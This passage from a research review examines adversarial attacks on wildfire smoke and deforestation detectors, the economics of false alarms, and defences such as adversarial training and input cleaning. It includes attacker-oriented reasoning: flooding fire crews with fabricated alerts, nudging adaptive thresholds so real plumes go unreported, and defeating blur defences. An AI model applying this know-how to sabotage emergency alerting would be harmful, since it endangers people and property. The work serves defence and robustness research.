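Many deforestation alerts come from comparing two images of the same place. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked models that do this and also name the type of land before and after each change. They tested six models on four image collections, using projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. Among other things, they measured the share of unchanged ground that a model marks as changed.

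| Collection | Scenes and pixel size | Unchanged ground marked as changed |
|---|---|---|
| HiUCD-Mini | City, 0.1 m | 5–18% |
| JL1 | Cropland, 0.75 m | 18–67% |
| LandsatSCD | Dryland, 30 m | 4–24% |
| SECOND | City, 0.5–3 m | 24–47% |

The ranges cover the six models. They include any false changes the models would have reported without an attack, so the attack itself caused somewhat fewer of them than the table suggests. The attack aimed at any wrong final label, so an attacker who cared only about false changes could probably create more of them. None of the four collections covers rainforest.

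If the agency already holds the older image, an intruder may be able to alter only the newer one. Doing so still cut the models' score for correctly labelled changes by 53% to 70%, compared with 85% to 90% when both images were altered.

Random noise had almost no effect in these tests, lowering the same score by at most 0.05%. But it was much weaker than the noise that led the model to mistake forest for mines in the Amazon result, with a standard deviation of half a brightness step compared with about 2.3 steps. The tests therefore don't show whether change detectors would withstand the stronger noise.

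Yu and colleagues also found that the attacks rarely transferred between models. Images made to attack one model reduced another model's score by 4.4% on average, compared with 88% for the target model. The strongest transfer, a 27% reduction, was between two models built on the same basic network. These results are better for defenders than Zhuang and colleagues' fog or Liang and Pun's attacks on everyday detectors would suggest. However, Yu and colleagues used none of attackers' methods for improving transfer, and they warn against relying on this result for security.

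### Noise on wildfire cameras

*Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models* (Ide and Yang, 2025) is the most direct study of smoke detectors. It introduces the Wildfire Adversarial Robustness Procedure (WARP), which works on any detector because it needs only the detector's output, not its gradients. WARP adds random noise to an image or pastes in a picture of a cloud, then records how the detector responds. Its drawback is that it doesn't search for the most damaging change.

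Ide and Yang trained two detectors, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR-l, on 2,704 images, about 90% of which showed smoke. YOLOv8n is a very small member of the YOLO family, and RT-DETR-l is a transformer with about ten times as many weights. Ide and Yang tested both on 1,661 unedited frames, all containing smoke, from mountain cameras in southern California.

The first test changes the whole image x according to this formula:

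x' = (1 − a)x + aσr

Here a is the noise level, σ is the standard deviation of the image's brightness values, and r is a random number drawn separately for each value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the detectors was widest at a = 0.210, where YOLOv8n lost 51% of its mAP and RT-DETR-l lost 87%. At a = 0.4, YOLOv8n lost 90% and RT-DETR-l lost 99%.

This is a much bigger change than the ones in the satellite studies. At a = 0.210, every brightness value first drops by 21%. If the image has a standard deviation of 50 steps, the noise added next has a standard deviation of 10.5 steps, over four times that in the Amazon test. Ide and Yang say the noise is barely visible and the picture mainly looks dimmer, so some of the lost precision may come from the dimming. A detector that fails under these conditions might have trouble at dusk or with a poor data link, but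 we can infer little from this about how it would respond to a designed pattern limited to small changes.

The drop in mAP also doesn't measure how many false alarms there were, since missed smoke lowers it too. In the example pictures, the two detectors seem to have failed differently. YOLOv8n became less likely to report smoke, and in one frame it stopped reporting smoke altogether. RT-DETR-l began to draw boxes around the sky, including one in a cloudless frame with a confidence of 0.59, which would have triggered a false alert at a threshold of 0.5. But these are only a few pictures chosen as illustrations, and the paper gives no count of such boxes.

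### Pasted clouds and an impossible average

For the second test, Ide and Yang divided each frame into a 25 by 25 grid and pasted a picture of a white cumulus cloud, 25 pixels square, into one cell at a time. This produced 625 altered versions of each of the 1,661 frames, so each detector processed 1,038,125 altered images.

They report two "flip probabilities". The first, α, is the share of positions at which the cloud makes a detector miss smoke it had found before. The second, β, is the share at which the cloud makes it report smoke in a frame where it had found none. They compute both shares for each frame, then average each over all 1,661 frames.

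| | YOLOv8n | RT-DETR-l |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with smoke found, no cloud added | 1,496 | 1,102 |
| Frames with smoke missed, no cloud added | 165 | 559 |
| Reported average α (found, then missed) | 0.00000867 | 0 |
| Reported average β (missed, then found) | 0.495 | 0.337 |
| Highest possible average β | 0.099 | 0.337 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the definitions. Only frames the detector originally missed can contribute to β, and each can contribute at most 1. YOLOv8n missed 165 frames, so its average can't exceed 165/1,661, or 0.099, and the reported 0.495 is five times that limit.

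The value for RT-DETR-l is possible but implausible. It equals the maximum, 559/1,661, which would mean that the cloud produced a detection at all 625 positions in every frame that the detector had missed. The number is more likely the share of frames missed without any cloud. Averaging over only the missed frames would make 0.495 possible, but then the exact match between RT-DETR-l's value and that share would be a strange coincidence. The α for YOLOv8n does fit the stated method, because it corresponds to 9 flips in 1,038,125 attempts.

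The text also seems to reverse the two directions of change. It says that one pasted cloud easily flips a "smoke" result, with probabilities of about 50% and 34%, and that both detectors are robust when they report no smoke. By the paper's own definitions, those probabilities describe the opposite change, from no smoke to smoke. The equations in the preprint, Ide and Yang (2024), are legible enough to confirm this, and the published article repeats the same figures and interpretation. Neither figure is usable as evidence about smoke detectors until someone reruns the test.

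Even a correct β would not be a false alarm rate, because all the frames contain smoke. A detector that changes its output from "no smoke" to "smoke" is now correct, although the box may be in the wrong place.

Ide and Yang's third measure is more useful. It counts how often a detector drew a box around the pasted cloud itself. A box counted if its overlap with the cloud was at least half of their combined area. YOLOv8n drew such a box at 32 positions and RT-DETR-l at 98, out of more than a million each, or about 3 and 9 in 100,000. These figures agree with the paper's frequency table but not with its abstract, which says that both models generally struggled to tell the clouds from smoke.

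Even those few boxes are not clearly false alarms, because most of them appeared when the cloud was close to the real smoke and the detector may have merged the two. In the preprint, 81% of the boxes from YOLOv8n and 88% of those from RT-DETR-l fell within a horizontal band across the middle, covering a fifth of the picture. Smoke usually appears there too, just above the horizon. The detectors may have partly learned where smoke tends to be, which would help an attacker choose where to place a false plume.

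Clouds can still cause false alarms despite the low rates. Clouds and fog caused more than four fifths of the CICLOPE false alarms that Gonçalves and colleagues collected. CICLOPE's simple brightness rule may explain part of the difference, and the choice of cloud may explain some of it too. A small, sharp-edged cumulus is much easier to tell from smoke than a bank of morning fog, and Ide and Yang pasted in only one picture of a cloud, at one size. They also didn't adjust the cloud to raise the detector's score, which an attacker would do.

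### From laboratory models to working systems

None of these attacks involved a system that sends alerts to a fire service or an enforcement agency, and such systems could be easier or harder to fool. Companies such as Alchera train on far more images than Ide and Yang had, and developers add images of the lookalikes that cause false alarms in daily use. That should make a deployed detector less dependent on shortcuts like the one in the Amazon network. But more training on clouds and fields doesn't necessarily help against patterns that never occur in nature.

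If the checking of alerts were automated, it could also come to rely on texture. Imazon, a Brazilian research institute, issues deforestation alerts based on satellite images with pixels of 3 to 4 metres. *AI-based Validation of Deforestation Using High-Resolution Satellite Imagery in the Brazilian Amazon* explains that people confirm these alerts mainly by eye, which takes a lot of time, and proposes a deep learning system instead, partly because such models capture complex texture patterns well. If one texture-based model checked the alerts of another, the same grain might fool both. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the two models might react to quite different grain if they used images from different satellites.

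Results from artificial pictures can also fail to hold for real cameras. In *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection*, Gaba (2025) pasted smoke onto smoke-free frames from ALERTCalifornia to train models that trace the outline of a plume. The models did well on the artificial pictures but poorly on real ones, and two standard methods for closing such gaps did not solve the problem. Gaba suspects that pasted smoke stands out from its background more sharply than real smoke does. Using image generators to make the smoke more realistic produced haze and visible flaws, though cutting out real plumes with soft edges was more promising. Although the study did not involve an attack, it suggests that forging smoke well enough to convince a reviewer takes some skill. Gaba did not test whether a detector trained on real smoke would accept a clumsy forgery.

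The most important missing experiment is to run a fabrication attack with a small perturbation budget on smoke-free frames from a wildfire camera, and count how many trigger an alert at the threshold the operator actually uses. The attacks by Chow and colleagues could easily be adapted for this, and public archives hold frames from the minutes before real fires began. A second step would be to compute the pattern on a public model such as YOLOv8n and test it on a commercial smoke detector, after compressing the images as the camera's data link does. For mining, the equivalent would be to repeat the Amazon attacks on a network that has learned to tell mines from fields, roads and riverbanks.

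Outsiders can do the first part of this work, but they need the vendor's cooperation to test a commercial detector. Vendors may have run such tests privately, but no results have appeared in the research literature, so a fire agency that wants to know how its own detector would respond has to ask the vendor.

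## What does a false alarm cost, and when is it right to respond anyway?

A fire service can be right to answer every alert even when it knows that more than nine in ten are false, because sending a crew to an empty hillside costs far less than letting a wildfire grow. An attacker who fabricates alerts therefore mostly wastes the service's money at first. The harm becomes serious when the service runs out of crews or reviewers, or when its staff start to dismiss real alerts along with the false ones.

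### An invented network

The numbers in this example are invented, and measured ones follow below. A network has 1,000 cameras that each send one image a minute, so the detector processes 1,440,000 images a day. It wrongly finds smoke in one image in 100,000, a rate 7,500 times lower than that of Alchera's detector in its test. That still produces 14.4 false alerts a day. The network also detects five real fires a day, each of which causes one alert, so the share of alerts that are real is

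5 / (5 + 14.4) ≈ 26%

About three in four alerts are false, even with such an accurate detector, because fires are so rare. The share of alerts that are real would be 58% on a summer day with 20 fires and 3% in a winter month with one fire every two days.

If an attacker adds 50 false alerts a day by altering about one image in 29,000, the share of alerts that are real drops to 5 / 69.4, or 7%.

To decide whether to send a crew, the service needs three numbers: the probability *p* that the alert is real, the cost *C* of sending a crew, and the loss *L* that an early response avoids if there is a fire. Sending costs C whatever the crew finds. Staying at the station costs nothing if the alert is false and L if it is real, which averages out at p × L. The service should therefore send a crew when

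p × L > C, or p > C/L

If sending a crew costs $10,000 and responding to a real fire prevents $500,000 in losses, a fire department should send a crew whenever the probability of a fire is above 2%. If an alert has a 7% chance of being a real fire, the department should still answer every alert when it knows nothing more about them.

| | Normal day | 50 alerts added | 231 alerts added |
|---|---|---|---|
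| Share of alerts that are real | 26% | 7% | 2% |
| Spent on false alarms | $144,000 | $644,000 | $2.45 million |
| Loss avoided, minus all dispatch costs | $2.31 million | $1.81 million | about zero |

Fifty false alerts a day cost the service half a million dollars daily, but a crew still reaches every fire. At about 230 a day, responding to alerts costs more than it saves. The service then has reason to ignore them all, so the attacker has in effect switched the network off.

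The more expensive a response is, the more likely the alert must be to be real to justify it. If evacuating a town costs $2 million and avoids a loss of $20 million, the evacuation is justified only if the alert is at least 10% likely to be real. Fifty added false alerts are enough to push the probability that an unchecked alert is real below that level, though nobody should order an evacuation without first spending a few minutes checking the alert.

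### Only 20 crews

The rule assumes another crew is always available. Suppose instead that the service has 20 crews and each can answer one alert a day. That is just enough for an average normal day, but random variation would bring more than 20 alerts on nearly four days in ten.

During the attack, the service receives 69.4 alerts. If it can't tell the real ones from the false ones, it answers 29% of them and reaches 1.4 of the five real fires. The other 3.6 fires grow, at a cost of about $1.8 million a day, more than three times what the same attack costs a service with unlimited crews.

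The shortage also raises the minimum probability for sending a crew from 2% to 7.2%. A crew that goes to one alert can't go to another, where it would have had a 7.2% chance of preventing a $500,000 loss. That chance is worth $36,000, which becomes the cost of sending a crew. In practice the service would rank its alerts and answer the 20 with the highest probabilities, so any information that helps with the ranking becomes far more valuable.

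Assuming that each crew can answer only one alert a day is pessimistic. If a false alarm took two hours, 20 crews could answer 240 alerts a day, and 50 extra alerts spread evenly would do little harm. To do serious harm, the attacker would have to send them close together, and they would do the most harm on a hot, windy afternoon just before a real fire.

### One camera and 1,440 alerts

An attack that overwhelms the crews may still leave reviewers plenty of time to sort the alerts. At two minutes per alert, one desk staffed around the clock can check 720 alerts a day. The normal 19.4 alerts take 39 minutes, and the 50 extra alerts in the attack bring the total to 2 hours and 19 minutes.

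A single compromised camera that sets off an alert every minute produces 1,440 alerts a day, twice what the desk can check. If the reviewer takes alerts in order of arrival, each new alert waits as long as the attack has already lasted, so a real alert that arrives three hours into the attack waits three hours. This is the informational denial of service that Huang and Zhu described.

Silencing the camera would stop the repeated alerts, and some software does it automatically. *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning* (2020) describes a Californian prototype that sends one notification and then suppresses the rest from that camera until an hour has passed without detectable smoke. This would reduce the 1,440 alerts to one, but it would also suppress the alert for a real fire in the same camera's view, so an attacker could use a continuous false detection to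 block alerts about real fires.

The prototype also adapts its confidence threshold. For each square of the image, it finds the highest score from the past three days at around the same time of day, and sets the new threshold halfway between that score and 1. This cut false positives by 30%, because fog and glare tend to return at the same hour. An attacker could exploit this method to raise the threshold without causing an alert. A score of 0.49 on an empty slope stays below the usual threshold of 0.5, but raises the next day's threshold to 0.745. A score of 0.74 on the second day raises it to 0.87, and 0.86 on the third raises it to 0.93. A faint plume on that slope could then go unreported. The paper includes no test of this attack, which would require precise control over the scores.

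### How many false alerts do real cameras produce?

*Lessons learned from operating a public wildfire detection system* (Govil, 2021) gives the best field figure for false alarms. Govil heads Open Climate Tech, a volunteer organisation that runs a smoke detector on public cameras in southern California. After a year of daily operation and several added filters, the system produced 20 false positives a day across 100 cameras, or one per camera every five days.

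Govil calls this rate very low, but if the software checks one image a minute, it is one error in 7,200 images, about 14 times the rate in the invented network. A thousand such cameras would produce 200 false alerts a day. With five real fires a day, 2.4% of alerts would be real, barely above the 2% at which sending a crew is worthwhile. Fifty fabricated alerts would lower the share to just under 2%. A service with this false-alert rate has almost no margin against an attack, and it depends on its reviewers even without one.

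Other systems have produced more false positives. The 2020 prototype averaged just under one per camera per day. The same paper cites an evaluation of ForestWatch, a commercial system, in Alberta, Canada. ForestWatch began with more than 300 false positives a day, and fine-tuning the camera settings reduced that to between 10 and 30.

Five real fires a day is close to the Californian figure for 2024, when cameras detected 1,668 fires, or 4.6 a day. Security Today (2026) gives a higher number, about 3,600 in a recent 12-month period, or about ten a day, with more than half detected before any 911 call. That would be over 1,800 early detections, but only 915 were reported for 2025, so the two counts probably use different definitions or periods. With ten real fires and 200 false alerts a day, 4.8% of alerts would be real. The Californian figures leave out false alerts, so they can't be used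 to calculate what share of the state's alerts are real.

### What do dispatches and fires cost?

Old figures suggest that $10,000 is a generous estimate for sending one crew. A US Forest Service study, *Costs of fire suppression forces based on cost-aggregation approach* (1984), added up staff and equipment costs and put a small engine with two people at $40 an hour. That is perhaps $130 at today's prices, so three such engines would cost around $2,300 for six hours. The invented $10,000 would therefore cover a bigger response than most single alerts would prompt, though the study found large differences in cost between agencies and regions.

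The loss is much less certain. In NNBW's *Cost of fighting wildfire* (2004), a federal fire manager in Nevada gives costs per acre for fires of two sizes.

| Location | 10-acre fire | 1,000-acre fire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from homes | $10,000 | $600,000 | $590,000 |
| Near homes | $50,000 | $4 million | $3.95 million |

An early response that keeps a remote fire to 10 acres instead of 1,000 therefore saves $590,000 in firefighting alone, close to the invented L. But most fires would stay small anyway. If an early alert makes that difference for only one fire in 20, L falls to about $30,000 in remote country and $200,000 near homes. With C still at $10,000, the service should send a crew only if the probability of a real fire is at least 34% in remote country or 5% near homes. On those numbers, it shouldn't send a crew to a remote ridge on an unchecked alert, even without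 an attack.

Fire damage, however, raises L. Puech, de Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending*, cite an estimate of $148.5 billion for the economic effects of California's wildfires in 2018, including destroyed property, health costs and disrupted supply chains. The Camp Fire, one of that year's fires, killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. A few disasters account for most of such totals, so L is enormous on a dry, windy day and small on a damp one. On dangerous days, a sensible service would respond to alerts that are less likely to be real. An attacker could also draw out the most crews on those days.

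L also depends on how much earlier the camera alert arrives than the first phone call. People in populated parts of California report most fires within about 15 minutes, and an alert that arrives after the call avoids little loss. In Arizona, the electric utility's meteorologist told Pineda and Peterson that the cameras notify the utility an average of 45 minutes before the first 911 call.

The U.S. Department of the Interior (2023) counts evacuation, sheltering and the economic effects during an incident among the direct costs of wildfire. If a false alarm emptied a town, it would cause many of the same costs.

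Checking alerts also costs money. Pano AI charges about $50,000 a year per camera, which includes its round-the-clock review centre. For 1,000 cameras that comes to $137,000 a day, slightly less than the invented network wastes on false alarms on a normal day, but the fee also covers the cameras and fire detection. At an invented wage of $50 an hour, one additional two-minute check costs less than $2, so it is nearly always worth checking before sending a $10,000 response, provided the delay is short.

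### Automatic alarms in England

Fire services faced the same decision with automatic alarms in buildings long before they had smoke-detecting cameras. The British government's *Economic and social cost of fire* puts the marginal cost of a fire in England at £20,900 in the year to March 2020, and at £45,900 for a primary fire, the more serious category. The full report defines marginal cost as the added cost to society of one more fire. This cost is an upper limit on the average L, because even a fast crew can't prevent all of the damage.

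If sending an engine costs £500 (an invented figure) and a quick response avoids the whole £20,900 loss, the service should go whenever a fire is more than 2.4% likely. If a quick response avoids only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 24%. When an alarm system mostly reacts to burnt toast, the chance that an alarm means a real fire could easily fall between those figures, so a service may reasonably want someone to confirm the fire first. English officials have long wanted fewer callouts to false alarms. According to *Trends in fire false alarms and fire false alarm policies*, the number of false alarms had fallen, but both the National Fire Chiefs Council and the fire inspectorate still saw room to do more.

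Official counts would miss some of the responses triggered by an attack on cameras. The Home Office records a false alarm only if a crew reaches the place and finds nothing, so it doesn't count an engine that control staff turn back on the way. Cal Fire starts sending resources while someone checks the screen, which would produce many such trips. The Home Office also defines a malicious false alarm as a call made to get the service to attend a non-existent incident, so a fabricated detection that passed for a software error would probably not be counted as malicious.

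### Do false alarms weaken later responses?

In the *cry-wolf effect*, people who have received many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. Tiredness and irritation can cause this, but correct reasoning can also lead people to do it.

Suppose the reviewers in the invented network dismiss 95% of false alerts and 10% of real ones. On a normal day, they dismiss an average of 13.7 false alerts and 0.5 real ones, so 3.5% of the dismissed alerts are fires. Because that is above 2%, the service should send crews even to alerts its reviewers dismissed. With 50 added false alerts, the reviewers dismiss 61.2 false alerts and still 0.5 real ones. Now 0.8% of the dismissed alerts are fires, so the service should not send crews to them. As a result, it fails to respond early to one fire every two days, even though its reviewers are as accurate as before.

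Some evidence suggests that false alarms also wear people down. Govil found users "less tolerant of false positives than they claim to be", and thinks that checking several false notifications makes the next one feel less urgent. Gonçalves and colleagues write that large numbers of false alarms in Portugal's CICLOPE network hide the true ones and reduce operators' trust. According to the 2020 paper on the prototype, Cal Fire and some local agencies in California abandoned ForestWatch because it made many errors.

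These reports come from developers presenting ways to reduce false alarms, and none measured how people responded to real alerts before and after a run of false ones. Giving up a bad detector can also be a sound decision. Cal Fire still supported the use of cameras, contributing at least $24 million to ALERTCalifornia between 2019 and 2024, according to FireRescue1.

*Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) describes a ten-week Australian field trial of camera systems in New South Wales and Victoria. Two of the systems analysed images automatically, and human operators checked the alerts. The operators identified all the false positives and passed none on, so false alarms were not a problem for the fire agencies. But when one company went back over its data, it found that operators had dismissed computer alerts for 10 of 16 fires that its system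 had failed to report.

That is a far higher rate of wrongly dismissed fires than the 10% assumed above, though it covers only fires that went unreported. Earlier false alarms may have played no part in it. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the operators lacked experience, or that smoke is hard to recognise through a camera. The trial took place in a mild autumn with only one wildfire, so operators had little reason to expect an emergency. Staff at one control centre did find the frequent alerts about harmless farm burns intrusive, but the smoke was real, and the trial's rules required the companies to report it.

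So the cry-wolf effect is plausible for wildfire cameras, but these accounts don't show how strong it is. An attacker may not need it, because when enough alerts are false, ignoring them can be the right choice based on expected losses alone.

### Why not raise the threshold?

A higher confidence threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more fires or finds them later. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured this with two small public detectors on 4,306 test images.

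| Detector | Threshold | Fire or smoke images missed | Other images that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.5 | 8.4% | 0.9% |

If the invented network's detector responded to a higher threshold in the same proportions as YOLOv8n, raising the threshold would remove about 10 of its 14.4 false alerts and save $102,000 a day, but it would also lose about 0.7 real detections a day, worth $340,000. The higher threshold would save money overall only if missing smoke in one image cost less than about 30% of L. It could well cost less, because a detector usually catches missed smoke in a later image, as Ranadive and colleagues found.

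Wang and colleagues report such delays in a comparison of several versions of an earlier detector, SmokeyNet, on the same wildfire videos. One version with a precision of 63% took an average of one minute to detect smoke, while another with a precision of 89% took three minutes. A better model can reduce this trade-off. Their own detector, which compares two frames, also had a precision of 89% but took 2.3 minutes.

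Other filters that reduce false alarms also miss more real events. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), filters for colour, size and confidence cut false alarms on still images from 19.4% to 8.9%, but detection fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. The developers designed the filters to work with a later check on video, so still images show them at their worst. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models, which raised false alarms on at most 2.4% of clear frames but found only 51% to 64% of the frames with early smoke. Giving them a reference frame raised detection to between 55% and 74%, but four of the six then made more false alarms. The test had only 112 clear frames, far too few to detect an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

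Sandireddy proposes choosing the threshold by the share of fires a service is willing to miss. The method sorts images known to show fire or smoke by score and places the threshold so that no more than, say, 5% score below it. It met its targets on average for both detectors. At a 5% target, between 1.2% and 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke set off an alarm, depending on the detector and on how the software combined its boxes. At a 1% target, the range rose to 6.7% to 21.9%, because the detectors gave some of the hardest fires very low scores. The target applies to all fire and smoke images combined, and at 5% the detectors still missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which is usually the first sign of a wildfire.

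The method limits missed fires but not false alarms, and it assumes that new images resemble the old ones. Fabricated detections break that assumption because an attacker who knows the threshold can aim above it, whereas fog exceeds it only by chance. If all 50 fabricated alerts in the invented network still scored above the threshold after it was raised from 0.25 to 0.5, the service would have fewer natural false alarms and fewer detected fires, and the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 7.2% to 7.4%.

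## Can the detector itself be made resistant?

Developers can make a detector harder to fool, but the defences tested so far either lose accuracy on ordinary images or work only within narrow limits. Training on attacked images does protect against fabricated objects, but in the clearest recent test an attacker could still halve the detector's accuracy. Some defences have mathematical proofs, but the most practical of these proofs cover only attacks that hide objects. None of the studies below attacked a smoke or gun detector that had such a defence.

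### Training on attacked images

*Adversarial training* adds an attack to each step of ordinary training. The computer first alters the training image, within a budget, to make the detector's loss as large as it can. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. With x for the image, y for the right answer, θ for the weights and δ for the change, the developers look for weights that solve this problem:

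minimise over θ the average of [the largest loss(x + δ, y, θ) for any δ within the budget]

The inner step is usually projected gradient descent, which takes several passes through the detector for every training image, so training becomes much slower.

Lébé and colleagues trained an SSD detector in this way on everyday photographs, then tested it against the TOG fabrication attack. The training had included attacks on class labels and box positions but not fabrication attacks. The table shows the mAP of the standard detector, the adversarially trained one, one with limited sensitivity (explained below) and one that combines both methods.

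| Detector | Unaltered images | Under fabrication attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 78.7 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training | 64.1 | 32.6 |
| Limited sensitivity | 65.1 | 8.3 |
| Both | 61.2 | 36.2 |

The attack could change each image by at most 5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. On these 300 by 300 pixel images, changing every value by about 2.5 steps out of 255 would reach that limit, though an attacker can change some values more and others less.

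With adversarial training, the detector therefore lost about half its score under attack instead of collapsing completely, but its score on unaltered images fell by 14.6 points. The training recipe also mattered a great deal. When the team followed the method's original recipe, the detector scored only 46.6 on unaltered images and 22.5 under fabrication. It did better with a different optimiser and without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the numbers between layers.

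The protection also depends on how closely the real attack resembles the ones in training. *AdROD* (2026) describes detectors trained on solid patches, then attacked with a semi-transparent pattern over a whole stop sign. A detector trained on patched stop signs performed worse than it would have against the attack it was trained for, and one trained on patched pedestrians performed noticeably worse still. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) discusses RobustDet, which first checks whether an image looks attacked and then uses different weights for attacked and ordinary images. RobustDet beat two forms of adversarial training on both kinds of image, but its mAP was still at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on ordinary ones.

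For false alarms, the obvious adaptation is to attack smokeless frames during training and teach the detector to report nothing. That runs into a limit peculiar to smoke. Suppose a distant plume covers 30 by 15 pixels and brightens each of their values by 10 steps. Its total change to the picture is

√(30 × 15 × 3) × 10/255 ≈ 1.4

A detector that ignored every change up to 5 would have to ignore this plume, because the plume is one of those changes. Better training can't remove this conflict. Developers can only choose a smaller limit or accept a detector that resists most patterns of that size but still responds to the ones that look like smoke.

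### Limiting how far the score can move

The detectors with limited sensitivity in Lébé and colleagues' study don't need attacked images for training. They have a *Lipschitz constraint*, which caps how much the output can change for a given change in the input:

change in output ≤ K × total change in input

In the earlier worked example, with 1,228,800 weights of 0.0003, K is about 0.33. Changing every value by four steps is a total change of 17.4, and 0.33 × 17.4 gives the same gain of 5.8 as before. Halving K would halve the gain to 2.9, and the probability of smoke would rise from 2% to 27% instead of 87%. But simply halving the weights would also halve the detector's response to real smoke. To lower K without losing sensitivity, a trained network has to find patterns that separate smoke from everything else by a wide margin, and it may not find enough of them.

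To apply the constraint, the team rebuilt nearly every layer so that it couldn't amplify differences between two inputs. They did not constrain the part that places the edges of the boxes. Training took about twice as long, but the finished detector runs as fast as a standard one.

On everyday photographs, the stricter of the two versions scored 56.6 on unaltered images, 22 points below the standard detector. The constraint reduced scores much less on narrower tasks. With driving scenes, the stricter version scored 76.8 without an attack, compared with 79.8 for the standard detector, and 74.0 under fabrication, compared with 21.1. With simulated runway views, it lost only 0.3 points on unaltered images and scored 45.8 under fabrication, compared with 4.3 for the standard detector.

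The runway result is the more encouraging one for wildfire cameras, since those pictures usually contain one very small object in a wide view. However, the limit on total change was 1, on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A change of that size, spread evenly, is a seventh of a brightness step per value and would vanish when a camera system rounds the values to whole steps. An attacker would have to concentrate it, for example by moving 2% of the values by one step each. The attacks in earlier sections made far larger changes.

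### Noise, clouds and harder examples

*Augmentation* means adding altered copies of the training images without computing an attack. Ide and Yang propose four kinds for smoke detectors: adding random noise, pasting in clouds, combining several pictures into collages, and cutting pictures into quarters. They leave detailed analysis of all four to future work, so they have not shown that any of them reduces false alarms in their detectors.

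The quarters are probably the most useful for that purpose. Many would contain no smoke, whereas about nine in ten training images showed it. Cutting also moves the smoke away from the horizon, where the detectors may have learned to expect it. Some evidence supports the use of collages. Ide and Yang cite an earlier smoke detector whose developers added 116 collages and 260 smokeless pictures, and report that this kind of preparation can reduce the false alarm rate.

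The other two proposals carry risks. Ide and Yang suggest noise levels from 0.1 to 0.4, and at 0.4 a faint plume would be invisible. If the image is still labelled "smoke", the detector can only learn to report smoke from other clues, such as the shape of the ridge, which could produce more false alarms. Pasted clouds may teach a detector to recognise cut-out edges instead of clouds. Gaba ran into a similar problem when models trained on pasted smoke did poorly on real pictures.

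*ARMOR* (2026) describes a substitute for adversarial training where aerial images are scarce. It blanks out the background around each labelled object and puts random patches on the objects, without needing new labels or computed attacks. The resulting detectors resisted realistic patches, including patches designed with knowledge of the defence. But the method concentrates on recognising real objects, and it removes the background, where a false plume or mine would appear.

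### Retrain first, or rebuild the data first?

Grupioni and colleagues want to rebuild the image collection before any adversarial training, because their network recognised mines by texture alone. In their view, "retraining a model that relies on a shortcut mostly hardens the shortcut".

For example, if developers add forest images with random noise to the training set and label them "forest", the network may learn to ignore that particular grain and rely instead on slightly coarser texture, which still separates all the mines from all the forest in the collection. It would then pass a repeat of the noise test but might still label a ploughed field as a mine.

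Ide and Yang instead try to get more out of the pictures they have, because real pictures of early smoke are rare and laborious to label. There is also some evidence that retraining can protect a detector against attacks it didn't train on, since Lébé and colleagues' detector resisted fabrication without having trained on it. Their photographs contained 20 kinds of object against many backgrounds, though, so texture alone would not have been enough to tell the objects apart.

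Training on new data isn't a complete defence either. The detectors that Chow and colleagues attacked had been trained on large and varied collections of photographs, and fabrication still cut their mAP to almost nothing. Varied examples remove shortcuts that might fail on ordinary images, but an attacker searches for any weakness that remains.

The case for rebuilding the data first is strong for a network trained without images of fields, especially as it would also reduce ordinary false alarms. It is weaker for a company that has collected images of clouds, dust and steam for years. Neither team has tested whether rebuilding the data or adversarial training should come first. A direct test would train four versions of the same network, with old or new data and with or without adversarial training, and count each version's false alarms on lookalikes and under attack.

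### Cleaning the picture

Software can also try to remove a perturbation before the detector processes the image, for example by blurring the image or reducing its number of brightness levels.

Using fewer levels helps less than one might expect. Suppose the software rounds each value to the nearest multiple of eight, and an attacker has raised a value by four. Half the time the rounded value stays the same, and half the time it rises by eight, so the average rise is still four. In the worked example, where the effects of all the values add up, the attack would lose almost none of its strength.

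Blurring the image is more effective. Replacing each block of two by two pixels with its average removes about three quarters of the attacker's gain, if the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated. With a budget of 8/255, the probability of smoke on the smooth, empty hillside then rises only to 27%, below the usual threshold. But an attacker who knows about the blur can shift all the pixels in a block in the same direction instead of choosing a direction for each pixel. With the same budget, this raises the probability to 61%, which sets off an alert.

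Blurring also removes the fine differences in texture and transparency that help a detector recognise early smoke.

A related method, *feature squeezing*, uses cleaning to detect attacks. It compares the model's predictions before and after reducing the image's colour levels and smoothing it, and treats a large difference as suspicious. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to Faster R-CNN and measured how well it separated attacked regions from clean ones. For fabricated objects, it scored between 0.54 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

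### Objects out of place

Li and colleagues proposed a check based on context. A stop sign usually stands near a road, so a stop sign in a kitchen is suspicious. Their system takes the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes and links each one to all the others and to the whole scene. For each class, a separate small network learns to compress and rebuild a description of ordinary regions and their surroundings. If it rebuilds the description of a new region badly, the system flags that region as attacked.

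The table shows the scores for fabricated objects on the same scale. "Sticker-style" means a visible pattern that the team added digitally.

| Attack and collection | Feature squeezing | Region alone | Region and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, VOC | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Faint, COCO | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Sticker-style, VOC | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sticker-style, COCO | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

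Most of the improvement over squeezing came from the description of the region itself, although Li and colleagues point out that this description already contains some information about the region's surroundings. Explicit context added 0.02 to 0.08.

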